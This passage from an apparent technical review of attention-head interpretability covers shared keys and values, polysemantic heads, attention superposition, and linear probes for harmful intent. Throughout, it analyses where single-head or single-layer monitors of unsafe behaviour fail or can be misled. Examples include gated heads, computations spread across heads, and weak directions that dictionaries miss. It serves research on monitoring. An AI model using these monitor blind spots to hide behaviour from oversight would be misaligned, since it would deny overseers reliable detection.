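Heads can share keys and values with surprisingly little loss of quality. *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which a single shared set reduced quality and sometimes made training unstable, while a modest number of groups came close to full multi-head attention. Adler considers this pattern consistent with his capacity theory, since fewer sets of keys allow fewer relations. But multi-query and grouped-query attention share keys and values together, so these comparisons don't show which of the two matters. For latent attention, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to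 Agentic AI* (2026) reports quality equal to or better than grouped-query attention. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) objects that a single latent makes all heads use the same representation. It proposes a shared projection with a small low-rank correction for each head, and reports better quality at a similar cache size.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs about a quarter of the cache of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its base model scored higher than its predecessor's on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge (74.1 against 68.3), and slightly higher on a long-text benchmark (45.2 against 44.7), but lower on maths problems in several languages (80.2 against 85.7). The newer model also has nearly twice as many parameters and was trained on more data, so the comparison shows that a model can do well with very narrow reading, but not that the narrowing does no harm.

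This evidence weakens the second step of the argument about monitoring. If language models needed to copy most of a position's content in each layer, cutting the readable dimensions to a quarter should make their performance much worse. They may instead learn to put the information that other positions use into the directions that the layer can read.

### What counts as one head

With shared values, "one head" no longer means a separate set of four matrices. *BELT* (2026) writes out what a group of heads adds to the residual stream, which in the notation used here is

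```
group output at i = Σ_h W_O^h r_i^h,     r_i^h = Σ_j a_ij^h v_j
```

Heads in the same group share the value vectors v_j, so if two of them attend in the same way, their results r_i are identical, and they act as one head whose output matrix is the sum of theirs. Elhage and colleagues noticed that two heads with the same attention pattern can move more information than one. With shared value vectors, this works only if the heads belong to different groups.

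A probe on a value vector in Llama-3.1-8B therefore monitors four heads, and an ablation that changes the vector affects all four, whereas a probe on r_i monitors a single head. In the DeepSeek model, the 64 results in a layer are different averages of the same entries, so they differ only in where the heads attended. The heads also share capacity when they write. Each group of eight heads produces 4,096 numbers, which the model reduces to 1,024 before the final output projection.

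Other recent changes make the OV matrix depend on the input. In the 36-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, each token uses 4 of 64 alternative value projections, so two tokens may pass through different value spaces. Other models multiply the head's result by a gate g_i, computed from the receiving position:

```
h_i = W_O (g_i ⊙ r_i)        ⊙ multiplies entry by entry
```

*A Statistical Theory of Gated Attention* (2026) describes the ordinary OV product as an implicit low-rank linear map, which gating makes non-linear. The gate adds no rank, because r_i still has d_head numbers and W_O still has d_head columns, but it lets a head output almost nothing. In one comparison cited by *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8% once heads had gates. A monitor that reads only attention weights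 would miss a head's near-zero output, because the head can attend strongly to a position while its gate blocks the content.

### Several behaviours without superposition

A neuron in a feedforward block computes one number and writes it along one fixed direction. If a neuron responds to both French text and car brands, its output points the same way in both cases, and later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish them. A neuron with several unrelated meanings is therefore always part of a superposition.

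An attention head can write to as many as d_head independent directions, as Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) of the AI company Anthropic explain in *HeadVis*. It can write the results of two unrelated behaviours along two of these directions, and later layers can separate them from this head's output alone. Such a head is polysemantic without needing superposition.

This distinction matters for the fourth step of the argument, that one head's activity does not identify one feature. A single number, such as an attention weight or the length of the output vector, may be the same for both behaviours. The full vector may still differ, in which case a probe on all 128 of its numbers could tell the behaviours apart.

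Luger and colleagues studied heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, with an interactive tool also named HeadVis. It shows where a head attends over a large body of text, and it breaks attention scores down into features from a learned dictionary of 10 million. If the vectors at two positions are sums of feature directions u_a and u_b with strengths f_a and g_b, the score (before scaling) is

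```
x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = Σ_a Σ_b f_a g_b (u_aᵀ W_QK u_b)
```

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features to the attention score. One head attended from "gleam" to the earlier line break after "dream". The score came largely from a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, paired with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. A similar sum for the OV matrix shows which features at the attended position lead to which features in the output.

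### The line-width head

Earlier research had identified a head in one of the first layers that helps the model track the width of a line of text. At each line break, the head attends to the previous line break. Luger and colleagues found two more behaviours when they looked at a wider range of text. The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. It also attends from later pieces of long words to earlier ones, for example from "ability" to "interpret".

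To check that the head itself distinguishes these cases, they collected its queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest outputs. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs alike, with few examples outside them.

Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that this head is polysemantic, but they have not established whether superposition is also involved. They have not run a stronger test, which would be to build three heads, one for each behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original. When they tested the behaviour for years by varying the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, an unexpected cut-off that had not shown up in the attention patterns or the feature pairs.

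### The answer-selection head

Another head was known for answering multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option and copying its label. The examples that activated it most strongly included sentiment classification and dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. Principal component analysis showed one continuous cloud instead of clusters.

In each feature pair, the key feature marked content as relevant, and the query feature indicated that the model was about to produce matching content. The OV matrix always copied the attended content. But the features differed between tasks, and the query feature for multiple choice never occurred together with the key feature for sentiment.

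Luger and colleagues then looked for other features that the head's key matrix maps to a similar direction as the "correct answer" feature. The closest ones also marked various kinds of relevant content, although they were nearly orthogonal to each other in the residual stream. The key matrix sends certain differences between these features to nearly zero. The null space is useful here because ignoring the kind of relevant content lets one head handle many tasks. For the line-width head's year behaviour, by contrast, the closest features were all about years.

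Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single behaviour, which may need many dimensions and may not split into simpler parts. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and their description of the head is too loose to test against every case. This head is hard to monitor for a different reason than the line-width head. Someone who had studied it only on multiple-choice questions would take its activity as a sign of such a question and would usually be wrong.

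### The same-set suppression head

The last case is a head in the middle layers that attends mainly between places, people and teams. Its attention made little sense at first. The head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets", although Jason Kidd is best known as a Nets player. In test sentences, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, more than to Modrić, who did.

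This suggested that the head attends to the item that does not belong. To test this, Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences listing five cities, one of them foreign, as "all cities in" some country. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Picking one of the five cities at random would select the foreign one 20% of the time.

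The head's QK matrix lowers the attention scores of a country's own cities by reversing the sign of their cosine with the country. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have an average cosine of 0.17. The researchers computed queries for countries and keys for cities, and subtracted the average of each set. A country's query then had an average cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities.

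The rule is much less clear on ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples involve no places at all, and others link places in the same region with no odd one out. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight fell to 0.08. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. This is well above the weight for Zambia, as the suppression rule predicts, but far below 0.87, so something else must add to the attention from Ivory Coast.

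The later head attended to the word "a", which is unrelated to Zambia, but it was responding to features for Zambia at that position. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written those features there. The attended word alone could not have revealed this, so a monitor that interprets attention by the words it links would misinterpret the later head.

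The three cases show that a head can have several behaviours, one broad behaviour, or one that is only partly understood. They don't show how common each type is, since all the heads come from one model and Luger and colleagues chose them because earlier work had described them or because they looked interesting. Some behaviours may also be spread over several heads (attention superposition), but Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

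### How many directions attention layers use

The outputs of all heads in a layer add up in the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, 32 heads with 128 output directions each could together fill all 4,096 dimensions. In practice they concentrate on fewer, as Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. They collected 10 million vectors for each type of activation, subtracted the mean, and computed the singular values σ_k, which measure how far the data extend along each principal direction. Their measure is the effective rank:

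```
p_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j
effective rank = exp( −Σ_k p_k log p_k )
```

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Values of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give 3.4, although the ordinary rank is still 4.

In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, attention outputs had an effective rank of about 2,520, or 62% of the width, while feedforward outputs and the residual stream were near 90%. Other measures gave similar results. Wang and colleagues set the attention output to zero, then restored its principal directions from strongest to weakest. Restoring the strongest 39% undid more than 99% of the damage to the model's predictions. The same recovery required 95% of the directions for feedforward outputs and 97% for the residual stream. These are averages over ordinary text, so some directions that seem dispensable could still matter in rare situations.

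The gap between attention and feedforward outputs appeared in all the models for which the paper gives figures, including GPT-2 (67% for attention and 92% for feedforward) and Pythia-2.8B (65% and 88%). The gap between attention outputs and the residual stream is less consistent. It reversed for Qwen3-8B on program code, where the effective rank was 2,410 for the attention outputs and 2,000 for the residual stream, and for Qwen3-4B on general text (1,122 and 990).

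To find the cause, Wang and colleagues separated the variation in the heads' results from the effect of the output matrices. The heads' results already vary more in some directions than in others, and the output matrices compress the weaker directions further. Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads write to overlapping sets of directions. If one head writes to dimensions 1 and 2 and another to dimensions 2 and 3, together they cover three dimensions, not four. The effect also occurs in models without grouped-query attention, so shared values are not the main reason.

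Some unevenness would arise even without training. Multiplying evenly spread head results by a large square matrix of random, normally distributed numbers gives an effective rank of about 80% of the width. The measured figure is 62%, so training seems to increase the concentration. No rank limit forces this concentration, since a layer's combined output matrix is square and could have full rank. Because the heads' output directions overlap, an observer of the residual stream often can't tell which head wrote a signal, a problem that a probe on a head's own result avoids.

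### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

Concentrated outputs also cause trouble for sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Some of these features never become active and are wasted. Wang and colleagues call a feature dead if it stays inactive for 10 million tokens. They trained autoencoders with 32,768 features, 64 of them active at a time, on three layers of Llama-3.1-8B:

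| Layer | Attention output: effective rank | Dead features | Residual stream: effective rank | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 | 75.7% | 3,664 | 0.06% |
| 15 | 2,506 | 54.7% | 3,611 | 8.0% |
| 23 | 2,654 | 56.7% | 3,634 | 0.09% |

A likely reason for the dead features is that training starts from random feature directions. Much of each direction lies where attention outputs hardly vary, so the feature responds more weakly than others, is not activated and therefore is not trained. The paper's remedy is to project the initial directions onto the 768 strongest directions of the data. With 50 active features, this cut the number of dead features in layer 15 from about 16,100 to 4. In a dictionary of a million features, combining the projection with an optimiser that updates only active features cut the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%.

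Projecting onto random directions instead made the results worse, which supports the idea that matching the data is what helps. But the remedy had little effect when training began with many active features and reduced the number later. Effective rank can't be the only factor, since layer 23 has a higher rank than layer 15 but slightly more dead features. Wang and colleagues leave the causal mechanism open.

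Dead features mainly waste computation and cause little loss of information. In layer 15, nearly half the dictionary's features were dead, but reviving them reduced the reconstruction error by only 5%. The dictionary covers the weakest directions poorly with or without the revived features. Among 25,520 live features in an autoencoder trained with the remedy for dead features, none had a cosine above 0.15 with the subspace where attention outputs barely vary. Either the signals there are too faint to learn from or they contain no separate features. If a rare but important signal were there, a monitor that relied on this dictionary would probably miss it.

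## Computations spread over several heads

Later layers receive the sum of a layer's head outputs, so a model can learn a behaviour that is spread over several heads. An attention unit (a rule for where to attend and what to copy) can therefore span several heads. If those heads also take part in other units, researchers call this attention superposition. A monitor on one such head would pick up parts of several behaviours.

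### Superposition, redundancy and composition

Several heads can also contribute to one behaviour in simpler ways:

| Arrangement | What the heads do | Typical effect of removing one head |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Each does the same job | The behaviour weakens or survives unchanged |
| Composition | Each does a different step, which makes sense on its own | The behaviour fails at that step |
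| Attention superposition | Each supplies parts of several units, which make sense only in sum | Several behaviours become less accurate |

The Zambia example is a case of composition, since one head wrote Zambian features at the word "a" and a later head read them. Removing heads does not always distinguish the three arrangements, because later components sometimes compensate for the loss.

Definitions of superposition also differ. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) expect units to span heads and heads to contain several units. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use the term only for layers that carry out more computations than the number of heads involved, so by their definition two heads that share a single computation are not in superposition.

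### Two heads that form a condition

The idea dates from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, which describes small one-layer transformers trained on skip-trigrams, rules such as "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4". All the rules started from the same earlier token, so another might be "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5". A head that attends back to 0 copies the same content in both cases, so it promotes both 4 and 5, just as the head for "keep in mind" also promoted "keep in bay". When there were more rules than heads, the models spread the rules over the heads, and each rule in the published example used at least two heads.

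Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) showed that two heads are enough for a large number of such rules:

| Text | Head A | Head B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | Attends to 1, promotes 4 | Attends to 0, writes nothing | Predicts 4 |
| 1, with no 0 before it | Attends to 1, promotes 4 | Attends to 1, cancels head A | No preference |

The two heads together implement a condition, and each has a clear role. After working this out, the researchers were no longer certain that their example was superposition. But trained models separated the roles less cleanly, dividing the rules between the two heads.

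Even the clean version would mislead a monitor that reads only head A. The head's output depends only on the current token, so it promotes 4 at every 1, including where the layer as a whole predicts nothing in particular. No probe on that output could distinguish those positions from the ones where the layer does predict 4.

*Gated Attention Blocks* uses a stricter test of whether one head is enough, in which a head encodes a rule only if the model still ranks the right token first when any combination of the other heads is missing. In a four-head model with five rules, four rules passed this test and the fifth depended on all four heads. The researchers then trained a replacement layer with eight heads to reproduce the original's outputs. Each head had a gate for every pair of positions, and a penalty discouraged several gates from opening for the same pair. In the replacement, every rule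 had its own head. The same input-output behaviour can therefore come from a layer that spreads a rule over several heads or from one that doesn't, and the training penalty affects which version a decomposition finds.

### More units than heads

A toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) is closer to the superposition of features. It starts from five known attention units. Unit u has a sparse attention pattern P_u, which changes from sample to sample, and a fixed, sparse OV matrix M_u. The target is the sum of the five units' outputs, followed by a ReLU. The model has only two heads. It learns a mixing matrix C, with two rows and five columns, that combines the five patterns into two and the five OV matrices into two. If X holds one token vector per row and c_u is column u of C, then

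```
pattern of head h      A_h = Σ_u C_hu P_u
OV matrix of head h    W_h = Σ_v C_hv M_v
sum over heads         Σ_h A_h X W_hᵀ = Σ_u Σ_v (c_u · c_v) P_u X M_vᵀ
```

The terms with u = v are the five units. Every other term is an error that combines one unit's attention with another unit's copying. These errors would vanish only if the five columns were all at right angles, which is impossible, just as it is for five features in two dimensions. The columns the model learned strongly resembled the arrangements in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If they formed a regular pentagon, for example, each unit's attention would also trigger two other units' copying at a strength of 0.31 and the remaining two at −0.81. The ReLU can remove the negative errors.

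The researchers tended to see superposition only when the OV matrices were sparse. This is probably because sparse matrices rarely write to the same output entries, so an unwanted negative term is usually the only term in its entry and the ReLU sets it to zero.

This toy layer differs from a real one in two important ways. Its heads can subtract one attention pattern from another, whereas softmax weights are never negative. It also places no limit on the rank of the mixed OV matrices, so the model is limited by the number of heads rather than the dimensions within each head.

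### Reversed preference orders

Greenspan and Wynroe (2023), in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, used ordinary softmax heads and a task that requires information from two places. The tokens are the numbers 0 to 11. Each text with a pattern to learn ends in 0 and contains exactly two signal tokens from 1 to 4, possibly the same number twice. The other tokens are noise. Each of the ten possible unordered pairs of signal tokens has its own arbitrary completion. A one-layer model with two heads of dimension 5 learned the task perfectly.

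Each head learned a strict order of preference and attended only to the highest-ranked signal token in the text. The two orders were the reverse of each other. When a head attends to a token, the text cannot contain any token that the head ranks higher, so the head can leave out the pairs that include one. In idealised form, the heads promote the completions for these pairs:

| Head 0 attends to | Pairs it promotes | Head 1 attends to | Pairs it promotes |
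|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first choice) | 22, 23, 24, 12 | 1 (first choice) | 11, 12, 13, 14 |
| 3 | 33, 34, 13 | 4 | 44, 34, 24 |
| 4 | 44, 14 | 3 | 33, 23 |
| 1 (last choice) | 11 | 2 (last choice) | 22 |

Suppose the text contains 3 and 4. Head 0 attends to 3 and promotes the completions for 33, 34 and 13. Head 1 attends to 4 and promotes those for 44, 34 and 24. Both heads promote only the completion for 34, so it ranks highest. The same reasoning gives a unique answer for every pair.

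The answer can always be worked out from both heads' outputs together, but not from one alone. If the two signal tokens are independent and each is equally likely to be any of the four, the best guess from head 0's output is right 7 times in 16, or 44% of the time.

The head dimension affected how the two heads divided the computation. In some runs, both heads attended to the same tokens to different degrees, which Greenspan and Wynroe call split attention. They saw this only when the head dimension was below 3. Two heads of dimension 1 could still solve the task perfectly, although their method was harder to understand.

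A single head can also solve the task if its dimension is at least 4. For example, it can attend equally to both signal tokens, with each token adding 2 points to every mixed pair that contains it and 3 points to the pair that repeats it. With 3 and 4 in the text, pair 34 scores 4 points, 33 and 44 score 3, and all other pairs score at most 2. With two 3s, 33 scores 6 and no other pair scores more than 4. Either head in the trained model had enough dimensions to do this alone, so the rank limit did not force the model to use both heads.

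### Tying features to single heads

Toy models show that computations can span heads, but not that they do so in language models. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention* (2025), looked for evidence in an 18-layer transformer at Anthropic, in work they describe as preliminary. They trained multitoken transcoders, networks that reproduce an attention layer's output using a large set of learned features, only some of which are active on any text. Each feature reads from one direction and writes to one direction. It moves information between positions with its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns:

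```
reading at source        s_f(j) = activation of feature f at position j
attention pattern        a_ij^f = Σ_h c_fh a_ij^h
result at destination    z_f(i) = Σ_j a_ij^f s_f(j)
```

The number c_fh measures how much feature f uses head h. Induction continues a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time, and the features for it relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction. Some other features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which no single softmax head can do.

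To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error as the unrestricted version. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens. The researchers considered these results moderate evidence for superposition.

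The single-head version is a special case of the full transcoder, so some loss of performance would not be surprising even without superposition. Redundancy between heads could also explain part of the gap. If two heads copy the same property with slightly different attention patterns, the full transcoder can combine them in one feature, while the single-head version needs two.

He et al. ran a related comparison with a different kind of replacement layer. They fixed its query and key weights to those of the original heads, which tied each learned unit to one original attention pattern. The share of variance that the replacement failed to explain rose only from 11.3% to 12.4%. This seems a much smaller penalty, but the two results are hard to compare because Jermyn et al. measured the number of features needed to reach a given error, and a small difference in error can correspond to a large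 difference in that number.

Jermyn and colleagues also found signs that computations span layers. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and a separate one for each layer. The joint version needed about half as many active features for the same error. This could happen without joint computation, because the residual stream preserves features from layer to layer and heads in both layers may read the same ones.

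### How many heads a learned unit draws on

The replacement layer that He and colleagues developed is called low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. It has far more heads than the original, but each has an OV matrix of rank one. A Lorsa head reads along a direction w_v and writes along a direction w_o:

```
activation    z_i = Σ_j a_ij (w_v · x_j)
output        z_i w_o
```

Only the most active Lorsa heads contribute at each position. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 original heads in each layer, and 128 of them are active per token. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 replace the 12 original heads in each layer, and 64 are active per token.

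One example from Llama-3.1-8B shows how several units can jointly identify a number. For the prompt "36+62=", three units retrieve the first number and three retrieve the second:

| Number | What the three units respond to |
|---|---|
| 36 | 27 to 43; last digit 4, 5 or 6; last digit 6, 7 or 8 |
| 62 | 38 to 63; 55 to 99; last digit 2 |

Each of the three units follows a simple rule that many numbers satisfy, but only one number satisfies all three rules. A monitor on any one unit would therefore detect a real property of the number but could not identify the number.

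He and colleagues then asked how many of the original heads each Lorsa unit draws on. They split every original head's output among the output directions of the Lorsa heads and averaged the results over more than a million tokens. For each unit in Pythia-160M, they counted the original heads needed to account for more than 90% of it:

| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1/2 |
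| 2 | about 1/4 |
| 3 | about 1/8 |
| More than 3 | about 1/8 |

The paper's main text gives the share of units spread over several heads as about 25%, but in this breakdown from its appendix the share is about half. The share also depends on the threshold, and here a unit that gets 88% of its output from one head counts as spread.

The method might also create some of the spread it finds. Heads in a layer often write to overlapping directions, so the calculation may credit a unit with output from an unrelated head. Luger and colleagues point out that rank-one units split a behaviour such as induction, which can copy many kinds of content, into many separate units. The percentages are therefore based on pieces of behaviours, and many of those pieces could belong to a few broad behaviours.

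Redundancy is another possible explanation. In Pythia-160M, one Lorsa unit that performs induction for the word "you" draws almost equally on two heads, both of which perform induction in general. This looks more like two heads doing the same job than like fragments that make sense only in combination.

### Weights that span heads

Bushnaq and colleagues, led by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, decomposed a model's weights instead of its activations. Their language model has 67 million parameters, four layers and a width of 768, with six heads of dimension 128 in each layer. The method, adversarial parameter decomposition, has three parts:

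1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder.
2. A second network estimates how much each subcomponent matters at each position in a text.
3. Training removes the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, fully or partly. Some of the combinations are random, while an adversarial search picks others to do as much damage as possible. Training penalises changes in the model's predictions, and also penalises marking many subcomponents as important.

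The method treats the query weights of all six heads as one matrix. A query subcomponent reads one direction V from the residual stream and writes a vector U of 768 numbers, 128 for each head. It belongs to a single head if the parts of U for the other five heads are zero. In the second layer, which Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, no query or key subcomponent belongs to a single head. They call this weak evidence that computations are spread over several heads, because a nonzero weight may have no effect.

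Previous-token attention gives stronger evidence that a computation can be spread over several heads. One head in that layer specialises in it and puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but other heads also attend to that token. A single query subcomponent, active on about 97% of tokens, interacts with a key subcomponent to make several heads favour recent positions. When the researchers removed this query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that normally attended to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on attention to recent tokens.

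The same query subcomponent also works with another key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common linking words. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, nearby in some heads and further back in others. A subcomponent for verbs such as "is" and "seems" is less spread out, lying mainly in one head and to a lesser extent in a second. It helps the model to detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is".

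The removal experiment shows that several heads depend on the same direction in the residual stream, but not that they perform a joint computation. Suppose six heads each had their own rule for attending to recent tokens, and all six used the same direction to form their queries. The six rank-one pieces would add up to a single rank-one matrix, so the method could represent them as one subcomponent. Training would encourage this because the penalty is lower for one important subcomponent than for six. Removing that subcomponent would then affect every head, even if the heads worked independently.

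The decomposition is also only partly faithful to the original model. With all subcomponents present, the loss was 2.72, close to the original's 2.71. With only the important ones, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8–12% of its training compute. The decomposition was fairly robust to short adversarial searches, but its predictions broke down after searches of 160 steps.

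### What would count as a confirmed case

In 2026, a month after Bushnaq and colleagues published their results on multitoken transcoders, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected attention superposition in real large language models but knew of no confirmed example. Jermyn and Luger contributed to both papers, so the papers do not come from rival groups. The transcoder results are statistical evidence about many features, while Luger and colleagues want one example that researchers can understand in detail.

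Luger and colleagues describe two examples that would convince them. One is a behaviour that is hard to interpret from any single head but clear when several heads are viewed together. The other is a behaviour hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active. They do not count the heads that together track line length in Claude Haiku 3.5, because each makes sense on its own.

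Previous-token attention in the Goodfire model would probably not qualify by this standard either, because the main head has a clear function by itself and the others also attend to recent tokens in a recognisable way. The model is also far smaller than the ones Luger and colleagues have in mind. The induction unit for "you" fails too, because it draws on two recognisable induction heads.

Their standard is demanding, but it depends on what researchers currently understand. The skip-trigram model looked like superposition until Anthropic's researchers worked out its algorithm. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) lists three reasons a head might seem uninterpretable: it may have several functions, it may be part of a distributed computation, or the researcher may have divided the model up the wrong way. Failing to interpret a head does not show which of these is true.

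A decomposition could be stronger evidence if it predicted the effects of removing heads it had not used in training. If the heads compute in superposition, removing one should cause specific errors in several unrelated behaviours. If they are redundant, removing any one of them should either change little or weaken the same behaviour by a similar amount.

### Is limited rank the cause?

The rank limit is one reason a model may spread a computation over several heads. Two heads with similar attention patterns can copy up to twice as many dimensions as one, so copying more than d_head dimensions takes more than one head. If this is why a computation is spread, its heads should have similar attention patterns but read different parts of the residual stream.

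Bushnaq and colleagues found roughly this pattern for previous-token attention. They compared the directions that five of the six heads read from, giving more weight to directions along which the data vary. These directions overlapped about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less. They say this weakly suggests that the heads read distinct subspaces, possibly to carry more information than one head could.

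Random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have little in common. On average, a direction in one has only 17% of its squared length in another. Heads with near-random overlap can therefore copy mostly different content, but this overlap does not show that training separated them to get around the rank limit. Overlap far below the random level would be better evidence.

The toy models show that computations can also spread over several heads for reasons other than rank limits. Two heads shared the signal-token task even though either had enough dimensions to do it alone, and the five units mixed in two heads without any rank limit. In the skip-trigram model, a wider head would make the same errors.

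*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies this freedom in transformers trained on artificial sequences with several independent hidden factors. Each factor needs its own update, and the model represents the factors in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream. The factors did not always have separate heads, because the task constrains only the sum of the heads' outputs. Some heads specialised in one factor, others combined to handle a single factor, and others contributed to several.

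A small example shows how this works. Suppose the update for factor 1 needs 70% of its input from the previous token and 30% from the one before. Factor 2 needs 40% and 60%. Two arrangements give exactly the same result:

| | Attention to the last two tokens | Strength of writing to factor 1 | Strength of writing to factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised: head A | 70%, 30% | 1 | 0 |
| Specialised: head B | 40%, 60% | 0 | 1 |
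| Shared: head A | 100%, 0% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Shared: head B | 0%, 100% | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the shared version, neither head's attention matches either factor's rule. Multiplying each head's attention by how strongly that head writes to a factor, then adding the results, recovers the factor's rule. The paper introduces a measure based on this, effective subspace attention, which recovers the contribution to each subspace even when the individual attention maps are hard to interpret.

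In this example, a tighter rank limit would favour specialisation. If each factor occupies k dimensions, a specialised head needs an OV matrix of rank k, while a shared head needs one of rank 2k. Low rank can therefore encourage or discourage sharing, depending on the task. Adler's construction for storing relations also assigns each item to one head, so limited capacity can lead heads to divide up the items without spreading any single item over several heads.

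The paper finds that the arrangement depends on the number of available heads, the training dynamics and the spectrum of the process that generates the data. The spectrum is a set of numbers that, among other things, governs how quickly the influence of earlier tokens fades. Head rank is not one of the factors, although in most designs adding heads makes each one narrower.

Training dynamics could also produce redundancy. Two heads with the same attention pattern receive the same error signal for their OV matrices, so training may improve both instead of only one. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, does little to prevent this, because splitting an OV matrix into two equal halves leaves the smallest possible sum of squared weights unchanged, as long as both heads have suitable attention patterns.

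To isolate the effect of rank, researchers would have to train models with the same number of heads and the same data but different head dimensions, then measure how far each computation spreads. Greenspan and Wynroe did something like this in their toy model, but the studies of trained language models did not. No direct evidence from language models therefore supports the third step of the argument about monitoring, that information overlaps or spreads because heads have low rank.

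For monitoring, how a computation is spread over heads matters more than why. If the heads are redundant, a probe on any one of them may detect the behaviour. If they have similar attention patterns but copy different content, a probe on one head can miss what the others carry. If the computation is in superposition, the probed head also carries parts of unrelated behaviours, which could cause false alarms.

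## Detecting unsafe behaviour from one head or layer

Probes on a single layer, and sometimes on a single head, can detect some kinds of unsafe behaviour with high accuracy, so a low-rank component can still hold enough information for some monitoring tasks. But a successful probe is easy to overinterpret, and the probes that AI companies have described for production use read many token positions and, in one case, every layer.

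### What a successful probe establishes

If a linear probe on one head's output can separate harmful from harmless requests that were not in its training data, the output contains information about harmfulness, at least for requests like those in the test. The head may not compute this information itself, since an earlier layer may have written it to the residual stream and the head may only copy it. The probe result also doesn't establish that other heads hold nothing relevant, or that the model uses the information, which would take a causal test to establish.

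*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) studies 12 small models and shows that a property can be readable without controlling behaviour. Other developers had edited four of the models to stop them refusing harmful requests. Probes detected harmful intent almost equally well in the edited and unedited versions, with AUROC differing by at most 0.003. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

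A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the property. In Llorente-Saguer's data, the main set of harmful prompts ended in full stops and the main set of harmless ones mostly did not. A classifier that used only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99, so the study removed the punctuation before training any probes.

A probe's failure is also limited evidence, because a probe can detect only what the model has worked out. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on harmful requests written in five simple ciphers. The probes had an AUROC of about 0.60 when the model could not decode the text. After the model was fine-tuned on the ciphers, the same probes, without retraining, reached up to 0.99.

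A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates required for ordinary traffic. Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of fitting a direction, which had average AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.975. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, they caught 80% and 71% of harmful ones. ShieldGemma, a separate safety classifier with nine billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30%.

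### Two illustrative cases

The numbers in these two cases are invented. The cases show how a single-head monitor can fail when a signal is spread over several heads or when one head has several behaviours.

**Spread.** Suppose an unsafe behaviour raises a reading in each of nine heads by one noise unit (one standard deviation of the reading's normally distributed noise). If the noise is independent between heads, averaging the nine readings leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise by three. If δ is the signal divided by the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

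```
AUROC = Φ(δ / √2)

one head       δ = 1     AUROC = Φ(0.71) = 0.76
nine heads     δ = 3     AUROC = Φ(2.12) = 0.98
```

The difference is larger at a low false-alarm rate. Heads that read the same residual stream probably share some noise, which reduces the benefit of averaging:

| Heads read | AUROC | Unsafe cases caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.76 | 9% |
| Nine, independent noise | 0.98 | 75% |
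| Nine, noise correlated at 0.5 | 0.83 | 16% |

Suppose a head is active 10,000 times: 6,000 for quotations, 3,900 for code comments and 100 for an unsafe behaviour. An alarm that responds to the head's overall activity, such as the length of its output vector, is right 1% of the times it goes off.

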